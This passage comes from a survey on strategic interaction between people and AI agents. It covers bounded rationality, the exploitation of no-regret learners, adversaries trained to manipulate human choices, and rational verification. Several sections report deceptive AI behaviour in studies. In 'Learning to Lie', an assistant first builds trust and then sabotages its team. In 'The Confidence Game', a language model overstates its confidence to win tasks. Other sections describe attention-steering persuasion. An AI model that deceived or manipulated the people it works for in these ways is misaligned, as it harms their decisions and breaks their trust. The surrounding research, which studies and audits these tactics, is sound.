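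*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) draws on a thesis by Leclerc, who showed that the game with the red and blue boxes has no Nash equilibrium when the players have these preferences. An equilibrium of that game requires players to randomise, and a player who distorts probabilities may prefer either box to any mixture of the two. Leclerc recovered an equilibrium by interpreting the mixture as the opponent's uncertainty about what the player will do. In this equilibrium the hider uses the red box about 5% of the time instead of 20%.

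Waldner and colleagues then had simulated people with prospect-theory preferences play seven small games against learning programs that maximised their average payoff. Neither side had a clear advantage. The simulations used three rules for setting the reference point, based on the player's own past payoffs, the payoffs the player expected, or the opponent's payoffs. In a coordination game where the players preferred different meeting points, the simulated people never won their preferred outcome outright. In Chicken, where each player hopes the other will give way, they did better than the programs under two of the three rules. Prospect theory does not specify which rule people use, so a modeller can change the prediction by choosing a different one.

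The simulations had no human participants, so they show what the parameter values imply, not how people behave. One game was meant to confirm that equilibrium can break down, but it cannot do so with the published payoffs. One player has the same best action whatever the other does, so standard game theory also predicts that both will settle on a fixed action.

### Players with little memory

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, or the odds of each move, and it changes state according to what it then observes. Modelling a player as an automaton limits memory directly. (Natural strategies, the short lists of if-then rules that a later section covers, limit a player in a similar way.)

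*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) applied this to a game between a poacher and a ranger, who each choose one of several sites. If they meet, the poacher loses 1 point and the ranger gains 1. If they don't meet and there is a rhino at the poacher's site, the poacher gains 1 point and the ranger loses 1. Both know the chance of a rhino at each site.

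Suppose there are four sites and these chances are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In the Nash equilibrium, the poacher goes most often to the poorest site (31% of the time) and least often to the richest (20%). Catching the poacher at a rich site is worth more to the ranger because it probably also saves a rhino, so the poacher has to go there less often to keep the ranger from concentrating on it. Few people would think of this, and a more natural habit is probability matching, or visiting each site in proportion to the chance of a rhino there, here 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

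The poacher's automaton stores up to M of the ranger's visits and chooses the site that looks best on that evidence. When its memory is full, each new visit replaces a randomly chosen old one. In simulations, its play came close to the equilibrium with M = 1,000 and much closer to probability matching with M = 10. A small memory makes the estimates of where the ranger goes fluctuate. When two sites both seem less guarded than usual, the one with more rhinos looks more rewarding, so the poacher favours rich sites.

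In the experiment, 94 people each played two 100-round games as the poacher against an automaton with M = 100. They earned $1 plus 10 cents a point. Most of them came close to probability matching in the last 25 rounds, and an automaton with M = 2 that counted each capture twice fit their overall choices best. A smaller group seemed to anticipate a ranger who matched probabilities, and an automaton with M = 10 fit their choices better. Some players stuck to one site or visited all sites equally, perhaps to finish quickly.

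The automata did much worse at predicting the order of the choices. The table shows how often poachers returned to the site they had just visited.

| Poacher | After being caught | After finding nothing | After catching a rhino |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 38% | 49% |
| Automaton, M = 2, captures count twice | 0% | 74% | 87% |
| Automaton, M = 10 | 43% | 85% | 92% |

Liu and Halpern point out that both people and automata were more likely to return after a success than after a capture. But people moved on far more often than the automata did, and anyone using these automata to predict the next move would often be wrong.

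Counting captures twice can improve the poacher's results, even though it looks like an overreaction. In simulations with the four sites above, it raised the poacher's average from 0.098 to 0.165 points a round, while equilibrium play guarantees about 0.10. The simulated ranger tended to return to the same site, so a poacher who avoided the site of a capture did well. Counting captures twice makes hardly any difference against a ranger who plays the equilibrium strategy.

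A small memory also makes model checking easier because it keeps the automaton small. With four sites, the automaton needs at most 60 states for M = 2 and 4,004 for M = 10, but more than 18 million for M = 100.

### The cost of leaving a habit

Quantal response treats a person who has bought the same brand for ten years like someone who has just walked into the shop. Hyland adds habits through the path divergence objective. An agent starts with habitual probabilities for its actions and pays a mental cost for departing from them. It maximises

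average payoff − (1/β) × divergence from habit

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the habitual ones. It is zero for an agent that keeps to its habits. The higher the rationality parameter β, the smaller the penalty for changing them.

In a one-shot game, the solution makes the probability of an action proportional to its habitual probability × exp(β × payoff). If all actions are equally habitual, this is quantal response with λ = β. Suppose instead that the payoffs are 3 and 1 as before, but habit gives the better action only 10%. At β = 1 the agent still chooses it only 45% of the time, compared with 88% without the habit. The reason is visible in the costs:

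| Chance of choosing the better action | Average payoff | Cost of change | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (habit) | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 45% | 1.90 | 0.41 | 1.49 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

Counting the effort, this agent would do worse by always choosing the better action than by following its habit. At β = 1, the better action's advantage would have to be about 2.2, instead of 2, for the agent to choose it at least half the time.

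The full model covers games with many steps and hidden information. In these games, the agent's habits include its usual beliefs about the world, and revising those beliefs also takes effort. As a result, the agent values information. Hyland tested this with a simulated agent in a maze, where one arm held a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 4. The agent could check a cue that showed which was which, in exchange for a deduction from its reward. Checking is worthwhile whenever the deduction is below 1. The agent followed this rule more closely as β increased. When β was low, it behaved more randomly, which was its habit. The simulation checks that the model works as intended and is not evidence about people.

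When several such agents play each other, their strategies form a free-energy equilibrium if no agent can improve its own balance of payoff and effort by changing only its own strategy. Each agent can have its own β, so the model can pair a hesitant person with a nearly perfect machine. Hyland proves that as β grows without bound for every agent, any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of ordinary game theory. It is a Nash equilibrium if the agents choose independently, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if a shared random signal coordinates them. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by deciding in advance to ignore the signal. The theorem assumes that the game has finitely many steps, that everyone knows its structure and the other players' strategies, and that habit gives every action a nonzero probability.

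The theorem does not guarantee that a free-energy equilibrium exists. One-shot games always have at least one when the agents choose independently. Whether general games with hidden information always have one is an open question, so a designer cannot yet assume that a model of a long negotiation has such an equilibrium to check. The model also does not specify what a person's habits are, so the modeller has to find that out.

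### How well the models predict people

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared most of these models on 13,863 choices from ten published datasets. The choices came from 142 two-player games that people played without repetition, mostly for a few cents a point. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest by the probability it gave to people's choices. A model could therefore score well only if its fitted numbers also worked, at least roughly, for other games.

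Nash equilibrium predicted people's moves poorly. In 82% of the games, people made moves that had probability zero in every Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium prediction could therefore be scored only when mixed with random play, which made up well over half of the prediction in the best fit.

Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on some datasets and worse on others, which suggests that errors that lower a player's payoff and limited steps of reasoning are separate features of human choice. Quantal level-k includes both and did best overall among the established models. The pooled choices were about 10^109 times as likely under quantal level-k as under random play, compared with about 10^90 times for cognitive hierarchy. These factors are huge because they multiply small advantages over many choices. A simpler combination, in which players know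 how reliable the others are, did slightly better, at about 10^110, with only two parameters, τ and a single λ.

A model may predict behavior well even if its parameters do not mean what their names suggest. In the quantal level-k model fitted to the pooled data, 32% of people are at level 0, which means they choose at random, although many earlier studies had assumed that hardly anyone does. The model's level-2 players also underestimate how often level-1 players choose the better action. When one action was 10 cents better than another, level-1 players chose it 83% of the time, but level-2 players expected them to choose it only 62% of the time. This may be a real human error, or the estimate may be compensating for the model's assumption that level-2 players think about only one type of opponent.

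The parameters also varied between datasets. Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5 as a general guess, and later researchers often treated this as established. Wright and Leyton-Brown put τ between 0.70 and 0.76 for the pooled data, but their introduction gives an even lower range, so the exact figure is uncertain. The median was 1.43 in one small dataset and only 0.22 in the four games with more than five actions per player.

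These variations could come from differences in participants, stakes or instructions. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, largely removed this doubt by drawing all their data from one experiment. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people, who got no feedback between games. As a benchmark, they trained a neural network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs. On the resulting scale, 0% is no better than random guessing and 100% is as good as the network.

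Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model with one step of reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion scored 82% with the same parameters for every game. When a second network could adjust the players' reliability and their beliefs about others' reliability to each game, with the depth of reasoning fixed at two steps, the score rose to 96%. Letting the depth vary too added only one more percentage point. How well people carry out their reasoning thus varies much more from game to game than how many steps they take.

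In more complex games, people responded less reliably to differences in payoff. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues built a complexity index from features such as the number of equilibria, the spread of the payoffs and the steps of reasoning a game requires. People took longer over games that scored higher, and in a second experiment they also felt less certain about them. The correlations were only 0.21 to 0.24, so the index captures just part of what makes a game hard for people.

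The 97% score concerns only the share of people who choose each action, and the models did not try to describe differences between individuals. The study also included only types of game with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. This excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where players must be unpredictable to avoid being exploited.

### Whether the same models fit language models

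In the two-thirds game, the human average of 36.73 corresponds to about three quarters of a step of reasoning. The five language models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested had averages ranging from 22.24 (about two steps) to 2.80 (about seven). The older models that answered 50 in the three-player version showed no steps of reasoning. Level-k can describe each of these models after the fact, but knowing one model's level is little help in predicting another's.

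Teo's proposed explanation is that textbooks and papers contain the solutions to famous games, so a language model can retrieve the answer instead of working it out, and the limits that produce human errors don't affect it. If so, unfamiliar games should produce errors of a different kind. Teo has not tested this, and one of the results Teo lists seems to contradict it. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a standard textbook game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Yet GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

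Language models show some human habits. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, the next move depended detectably on the last result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 runs with language models. The models followed such rules more rigidly than people did. Both then played against two simple programs. The first repeated a winning move and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The language models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it on average, and people 2.0 ahead. The second program repeated a losing move and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of this program, and the models finished 6.4 behind. A single number for skill or reliability cannot describe both results. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones spot such patterns better than people do, as the previous section described.

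Language models choose words with a formula of the same shape as quantal response, but the exponent in their formula contains scores for possible next words rather than payoffs in the game. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will make a mistake less often when that mistake would lower its payoff more. Researchers have to measure this for each model, and probably for each new version.

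### Using a fitted model in a proof

A proof that assumes quantal response with a certain λ covers only players who choose in that way, and it is risky to apply a λ estimated in one setting to another. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a λ of 0.16 for level-1 players, with payoffs in cents. With that λ, a level-1 player choosing between two contracts that differ by $1 would pick the worse one about once in nine million choices. No designer should promise a customer such a low error rate, but a proof checker would accept the proof because the error lies in the assumption.

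A person's choices can also depend on the opponent. Teo lists an experiment in which people guessed significantly lower numbers in a guessing game when they played against language models than when they played against people. A parameter fitted to games between people may therefore be wrong for games between people and artificial agents, even if the rules and stakes are the same. A parameter that fits the average person is also a poor guide to the worst-placed one. If a third of buyers really choose at random, a guarantee about the average buyer is of little use to them.

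A designer can instead try to prove a property for a whole range of values of λ, but checking only the two ends of the range is not enough. Suppose the designer of the game with the red and blue boxes wants to show that the guesser names red at most 60% of the time. This holds at λ = 0 (50%) and at λ = 10 (57%), but not at λ = 1, where the guesser names red 72% of the time.

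## How a stronger agent gains from a weaker one

In rock-paper-scissors, a good prediction brings an immediate gain. Most important interactions last longer, and the weaker party learns during them. Besides responding to the weaker party's habits, a stronger party can then act now to change what the weaker one does later, and can shape what it notices or believes. Theorists have worked out how far this can go when the weaker party is a learning algorithm. The evidence about people is limited to a few experiments.

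### Steering a learning algorithm

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies two players who repeat the same game for many rounds. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the other player's moves. Under a no-regret algorithm, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. The other player, the optimizer, knows the learner's payoffs and plans ahead.

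The benchmark for the optimizer is the Stackelberg value, the amount it would earn per round by committing in advance to its best strategy if the learner then chose a best response and broke ties in the optimizer's favour. In the earlier bargaining example, where the seller would accept $20 and the buyer would pay up to $70, the seller can commit to a price of $69. The buyer gains $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so the seller takes $49 of the $50 gain. The optimizer never earns less by committing than it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its equilibrium strategy.

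Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The optimizer repeats the strategy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, and a no-regret learner can choose such replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. For example, a seller who asks $69 every day will teach a no-regret buyer to accept. The proof needs one mild condition, that the learner has no action for which some mixture of its other actions always does at least as well.

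The optimizer can earn less than the Stackelberg value when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) constructs a game in which two learners each earn 1 by coordinating on either of two outcomes. The optimizer has only one action and earns 1 in one of these outcomes and 0 in the other. The learners can settle on the outcome where the optimizer earns 0 and have no regret, although the Stackelberg value is 1. If the learners meet a stricter version of the no-regret condition, the optimizer is still guaranteed a lower minimum. D'Andrea casts a person as the optimizer and algorithms as the learners, which the mathematics allows because the advantage goes to whichever side plans ahead.

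In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, the Stackelberg value is also an upper limit on what the optimizer can average in the long run against any no-regret learner. In rock-paper-scissors this value is 0, so a no-regret learner eventually stops losing on average to any opponent, even if it knows nothing about that opponent at the start.

People often don't meet the no-regret condition. Suppose a light shows red 70% of the time and green 30%, and a person guesses the next colour in the same proportions, much as most of the poachers in the previous section chose their sites. The person will be right 58% of the time, but always guessing red would be right 70%. The person's regret therefore grows with every round, so neither the floor nor the ceiling applies.

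### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. They keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and give almost no probability to an action whose total falls far enough behind another's. Multiplicative weights, a common example, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total. Deng and colleagues show that in some games an optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value per round against every mean-based learner, so its total gain above that value grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

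In the example, the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three. Each cell below lists the optimizer's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| Optimizer plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, Mid becomes the learner's best response and the optimizer loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, but the optimizer wins 2 in half the rounds and loses 2 in the other half, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

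Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner starts with Left and then always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500. The learner's running totals are as follows.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
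| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game over |

While the optimizer plays Top, Left looks best to the learner and the optimizer earns nothing, but it sets up its later gains by pushing Mid's total down to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Mid is now the learner's best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right instead. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900. Actual mean-based algorithms don't reliably pick the leading action when totals are close, but Deng and colleagues prove that this reduces the optimizer's earnings by only a vanishing share. With their shrinking number, the optimizer's average approaches 1 a round.

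The learner finishes with a total of 0. It would also have earned 0 by playing Mid or Right throughout, so it has no regret. Nor has it lost anything compared with the Stackelberg outcome, where it also averages 0. But it missed the 450 points it would have earned by playing Mid in the last 450 rounds. An optimizer's gain from steering is therefore a poor measure of the harm to the learner.

In other games the learner loses what the optimizer gains. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) recounts a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues on repeated auctions with one buyer. If the buyer bids with a common mean-based algorithm, the seller can design the auctions to take nearly all the value that the trades create, leaving the buyer with less than a strategic buyer would keep.

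### Learning without swap regret

The learner in the example could have protected itself by keeping its swap regret low, not just its ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner's earnings with what it would have earned by playing one action in every round. Swap regret groups the rounds by the action the learner played (Left, Mid or Right) and measures how much more it could have earned by replacing that action with another throughout each group. In the example, the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in the rounds when it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner, whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero, would have detected this during the game and switched to Mid, and the optimizer would have started losing 2 a round.

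Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer's long-run average payoff against a no-swap-regret learner cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. Across all the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, the optimizer's moves form a mixture. The learner's action must be nearly a best response to that mixture, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimizer could have committed to the same mixture openly, so it earns at most the Stackelberg value in each group of rounds, and so overall. With only two actions, every no-regret learner also has no swap regret, which is why the example needed three. A 2005 method by Blum and Mansour turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so anyone designing a learning agent can use this defence.

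The converse also holds, in that only no-swap-regret learners have this protection whatever the optimizer's payoffs are. Suppose that some way of playing makes a learner's swap regret keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The frequencies with which pairs of actions occur then lie outside the set of frequencies possible without swap regret. That set is convex, a shape with no dents, so a flat surface separates the learner's frequencies from it. The surface corresponds to payoffs under which those frequencies earn the optimizer more than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can average within the set. An optimizer with those payoffs can exploit the learner if the learner's rule depends only on the learner's own payoffs. A learner with swap regret may still be safe against one particular opponent, but it would have to know that opponent's payoffs.

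This defence may do little for the weaker party, because the limit it places on the other side's gain may already be very high. The buyer who learns without swap regret still pays $69 and keeps $1. To do better, the buyer would have to refuse offers worth accepting in the hope of a lower price later, and learning from past payoffs does not lead the buyer to do that.

The stronger party may not need to plan its moves. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that when people let no-regret agents play for them, a person can gain by giving their own agent false information. In one example, two firms' agents decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Profits are scaled so that each firm earns 100 when both report their production costs truthfully. If one firm tells its agent that its costs are a quarter lower than they are, the agent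 produces more and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's profit rises to 112.5, its Stackelberg value, and the other's falls to about 56, even though the losing firm's agent responds as well as it can to the output it sees.

The other firm can use the same trick. When both firms choose their best false report, each understates its costs by a fifth and earns a profit of 72. Customers benefit, because the firms produce more and the price falls. The calculation assumes that the agents settle into equilibrium, which theory guarantees for this type of market but not for every game.

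### Whether planning is too hard to matter

An optimizer with three actions and 1,000 rounds has 3^1000 possible sequences of moves, far too many to try. Whether it can find the best one quickly by another method depends on the type of game. The most general results are in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), which assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's exact rule and can therefore calculate the learner's next mixture of actions.

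In zero-sum games, the optimizer can do nearly as well as possible by playing a best response to the learner's next mixed strategy in every round. This earns at least the value of the game each round, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other plan could earn. The possible gains are also small. Bounds that Assos and colleagues derived for multiplicative weights imply that in 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with a typical learning rate of 0.01, even the best plan gains less than 0.02 a round. In a million rounds with a rate of 0.001, it gains less than 0.002 a round.

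In general-sum games, where interests partly overlap, finding the best plan is hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no fast method can guarantee a payoff that falls short of the best plan's by less than a certain fixed amount per round. "Fast" means that computing time grows only as a power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The result covers every mean-based learner that drops trailing actions quickly enough, and it holds even if the optimizer may randomise. Assos and colleagues had earlier proved a narrower result, with a gap of only one round's payoff, for a learner that always plays the action with the highest total.

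The new proof builds games in which a good plan would solve the independent set problem, which is to pick as many points of a network as possible without picking two that are linked. For each point it picks, the optimizer must spend rounds preparing the learner before it can collect a reward, much as it played Top before profiting from Bottom. Additional learner actions limit the reward if the optimizer prepares two linked points.

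This hardness result protects few agents from exploitation. The proof requires the number of actions to grow with the number of rounds, so it doesn't apply to a game with only three actions. It also concerns finding the best plan, but an exploiter needs only a profitable one. As Assos and colleagues point out, an optimizer can quickly compute the strategy that secures the Stackelberg value, and researchers have found fast steering plans for particular games, including some auctions. To rely on hardness, a designer would have to show that every seriously damaging plan is hard to find in the game at hand, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

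### Adversaries trained on human choices

A program can estimate a person's learning rule from data, although nobody can write down the exact rule. The agents in the recent contests described earlier were not trained to exploit human weaknesses. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had already trained agents to do this in much simpler tasks and tested them on people.

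Researchers first recorded how people behaved in an ordinary version of a task and trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict their next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, because training it on people would have taken far too many rounds. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. In the tasks where the adversary reacted to the individual, the network tracked each person's choices and passed a summary of them to the adversary.

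In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 rounds. The 157 people who faced it chose the target 70% of the time.

In simulations against the network, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to pick that square and see them. If the player strayed, the adversary temporarily rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such try.

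The adversary depended on a good model of its opponent. The version trained on human data reached only 55% against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and the version trained on Q-learning reached only 58% against the network that imitated people. Even the version trained on human data did better against that network (76%) than against real people. Players could have limited the damage by ignoring the feedback and always choosing the same square, which would have earned them all 25 of that square's rewards whatever the adversary did. This works here only because the rules fix the number of rewards.

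In the second task, people had to press a key for one symbol, which appeared in 90% of 350 rounds, and hold back for another. The adversary could only reorder the symbols and did not see the person's responses. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. This modest effect shows that an adversary can do some harm using a fixed schedule and no knowledge of the individual.

The third task was the closest to a business relationship. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to a trustee. The researchers tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously early on, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two sides' total earnings as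 equal as possible, left a smaller gap than random repayment did. The same knowledge of people therefore served either purpose, depending only on the goal the researchers set.

*Learning to Lie* (2025), a later study, moved from single players to teams. An AI assistant behaved harmlessly towards each human team for 10 rounds, then tried to damage the team's decisions for 15. With 13 teams, the assistant used a machine-learning model of its teammates, and the teams' scores fell significantly below the level projected from the early rounds. With 12 other teams, it used a model from cognitive psychology, and the drop was too small to rule out chance. The samples are small, and the projection assumes that teams would otherwise have kept up their early pace. Still, the difference between the two attacks was statistically significant, which suggests that an assistant does more damage when it predicts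 people better.

Researchers have also started looking for ways to detect this kind of steering. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units to human choices, so that they could see which part of the choice process an adversary changes. In the task with the two squares, they found that the adversary caused a significant shift only in the point where preferences settle after unrewarded choices. That would fit the tactic of making the other square seem unrewarding. The researchers propose using such analyses to audit systems that control rewards. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applies the task with two options and the trust task to language models, to test whether an adversary can steer them too. If it can, people who let a model act for them may swap their own weaknesses for the model's.

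### Choosing what to mention

A seller can also influence a choice without controlling any rewards, by steering the buyer's attention. In Hyland's model, each option has a value on every feature, and each feature has a weight, called its salience. The weights add up to 1, and mentioning a feature raises its weight. The buyer prefers the option with the highest weighted total.

In Hyland's example, a student choosing a degree cares about expected salary and the difficulty of the course. Medicine pays more, but computer science is easier.

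| Degree | Value of salary | Value of difficulty | Total with equal weights | Total with 20% on salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50 | 20 | 35 | 26 |
| Medicine | 80 | 10 | 45 | 24 |

The student switches to computer science when the weight on salary drops below 25%. An adviser who wants to fill places in computer science therefore repeatedly mentions how hard medicine is. In the model, the weights vary somewhat from one decision to the next, and each mention shifts their average. Suppose the student starts with two "votes" each for salary and difficulty, and every mention of difficulty adds one vote for it. After five mentions, the average weight on salary is two ninths, or 22%, and the student prefers computer science on average.

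A seller cannot make every option score highest by changing how much weight each feature gets. Suppose three options have values of 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 1.1 and 1.1 on two features. Neither of the first two beats the third on both features. Yet for any non-negative weights that add up to 1, one of the first two scores at least 1.5, while the third scores 1.1. Hyland shows how to check any option in a finite list. The seller looks for weights of this kind that give the option at least as high a total as each of its rivals. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether such weights exist and find them if they do.

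The test is as useful for protecting the buyer as it is for helping the seller. If it finds no suitable weights for an overpriced option, no seller, however capable, can make that option the buyer's favourite through emphasis alone. This guarantee holds only if the seller cannot change the buyer's values or beliefs and the buyer really does add up features in this way. It does not cover options for which the test does find such weights, and a seller who can choose which options to show can remove the rivals that would have kept a bad option from becoming the favourite.

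Hyland's seller knows the buyer's values but has to find out which features the buyer focuses on. In an interview phase, it asks the buyer to compare pairs of options, choosing each question by how much it expects to learn from the answer. In a persuasion phase, it keeps mentioning features until it is confident that the weights the buyer gives them are close to its target. Both phases worked in simulations, where the buyer was a program that followed the model's assumptions. Hyland did not test them on people and notes that real decisions are known to violate some of those assumptions.

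### Overstating confidence to win work

An agent can also gain by misleading people about itself. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) considers a user who can either do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an agent a fee smaller than the cost of that effort to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. It keeps the fee even if it fails. Suppose success is worth $100 to the user, her own effort costs $40 and the fee is $10. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%, so an agent with a lower chance has a reason to exaggerate.

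Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round model, even though the user remembers failures and may hire the agent again. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would put a failure after a confident report down to bad luck, so the agent would exaggerate, knowing that its reputation was safe. An agent whose reputation for honesty is high enough to survive a failure reports high confidence on every task. If one failure would destroy the user's trust, the agent exaggerates only some of the time, unless it cares enough about the current fee to risk the next one.

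The user sees the result only when she delegates, so an agent can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. The user then does the task herself and learns nothing about the agent's ability. In the model, agents understate a high chance of success only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that it could not misreport that chance by mistake. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Where the theory predicts that an agent would always exaggerate, the model did so 72% of the time. It seems to have exaggerated less often than predicted because it put the chance that the user would act on a confident report at only 68% on average, when in fact she was certain to. A model that predicted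 users better would presumably exaggerate more.

The model also exaggerated on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances of being right. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 in the game. Its reports were also less informative in the game. On average, it was 14 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, compared with 29 points when asked directly.

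Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the benefit that an honest agent would have brought her. About 71% of that loss cannot be recovered, because a report that is high for good and bad prospects alike does not contain the information she needs. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerates would therefore lose almost half of the benefit. The size of these losses depends on the payoffs and beliefs that the researchers chose. The user in all these experiments was a formula that updates its beliefs perfectly, so the experiments measure a real model's behaviour but not a real person's response to it.

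More capable agents would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user is better off with no agent until 64% of agents have high ability, and she still loses 36% of the potential benefit when all of them do. Changing how the agent earns its fee addresses the cause more directly, but paying only for success would not be enough. An agent that earns $10 for success and has a 30% chance of succeeding still expects to gain $3 from a false report. If it also had to pay $5 for each failure, it would expect to lose 50 cents, so it would have no financial reason to make the false report even if it didn't care about its reputation.

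## Verification that assumes every agent is rational

Charging an agent for each failure discourages false reports only if the agent responds to money. Rational verification builds this kind of assumption into a proof. It covers only the runs that can occur when every agent pursues its own goal as well as it can, given what the others do, rather than every run the rules allow. With fewer runs to cover, a designer can prove stronger claims, but those claims hold only if the agents behave this way.

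*Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) presented the method as a counterpart to model checking for systems whose agents act for different owners. One example is eBay, where each auction has a deadline and some bidders wait until the last moment. A model that includes what the bidders want can predict these late bids, whereas an ordinary model only allows them along with every other pattern of bidding.

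### Goals, equilibria and two questions

Suppose an agent offers a person a deal. The person can decline or accept. If they accept, the agent then chooses whether to treat them fairly or exploit them.

| What happens | Person gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Person stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Person enters, agent is fair | 3 | 1 |
| Person enters, agent exploits | 0 | 3 |

The designer first writes the states and moves as a model, as in ordinary model checking, and then gives each player a goal, usually a formula of linear temporal logic. A player with such a goal prefers every run that satisfies it to every run that doesn't, and has no other preferences. This can't represent the person here, who ranks three outcomes. The designer can instead give each state a number for each player and assume that each player maximises the average of its own numbers over the endless run, which is called a mean-payoff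 goal. The three outcomes here are end states that repeat forever, so the averages equal the numbers in the table.

No equilibrium includes entry, because the agent earns more by exploiting a person who enters, and that person would have done better to stay out. Staying out is an equilibrium if the agent plans to exploit anyone who enters.

Finally, the designer writes a specification, such as G(not exploited), and checks whether it holds in at least one equilibrium (E-Nash) or in all of them (A-Nash). In this game both checks succeed, so rational verification confirms that the person is never exploited.

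E-Nash and A-Nash can have different answers. If fair treatment also earned the agent 3, the person would enter and be treated fairly in one equilibrium, but would stay out in another because the agent plans to exploit. "The person enters" would then hold in some equilibria but not all. A yes to E-Nash gives a weaker party little assurance, because the players may settle on a different equilibrium. A yes to A-Nash is stronger, but the answer is also yes when a game has no equilibrium, so a designer has to check separately that one exists.

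The result also depends on whether players may randomise. In the version where fairness also earns the agent 3, the agent could exploit the person 30% of the time without reducing its own payoff. The person would still enter, since the average payoff of 2.1 is more than 2. A check limited to deterministic strategies misses this equilibrium and wrongly rules out exploitation.

### A tool for checking equilibria

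*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, which considers deterministic strategies. The user describes each agent in a simple modelling language by listing the true-or-false variables it controls and the rules for changing them. Each rule has a condition, and an agent has a choice whenever several of its rules apply. The user also enters a temporal-logic goal for each agent and a claim to check.

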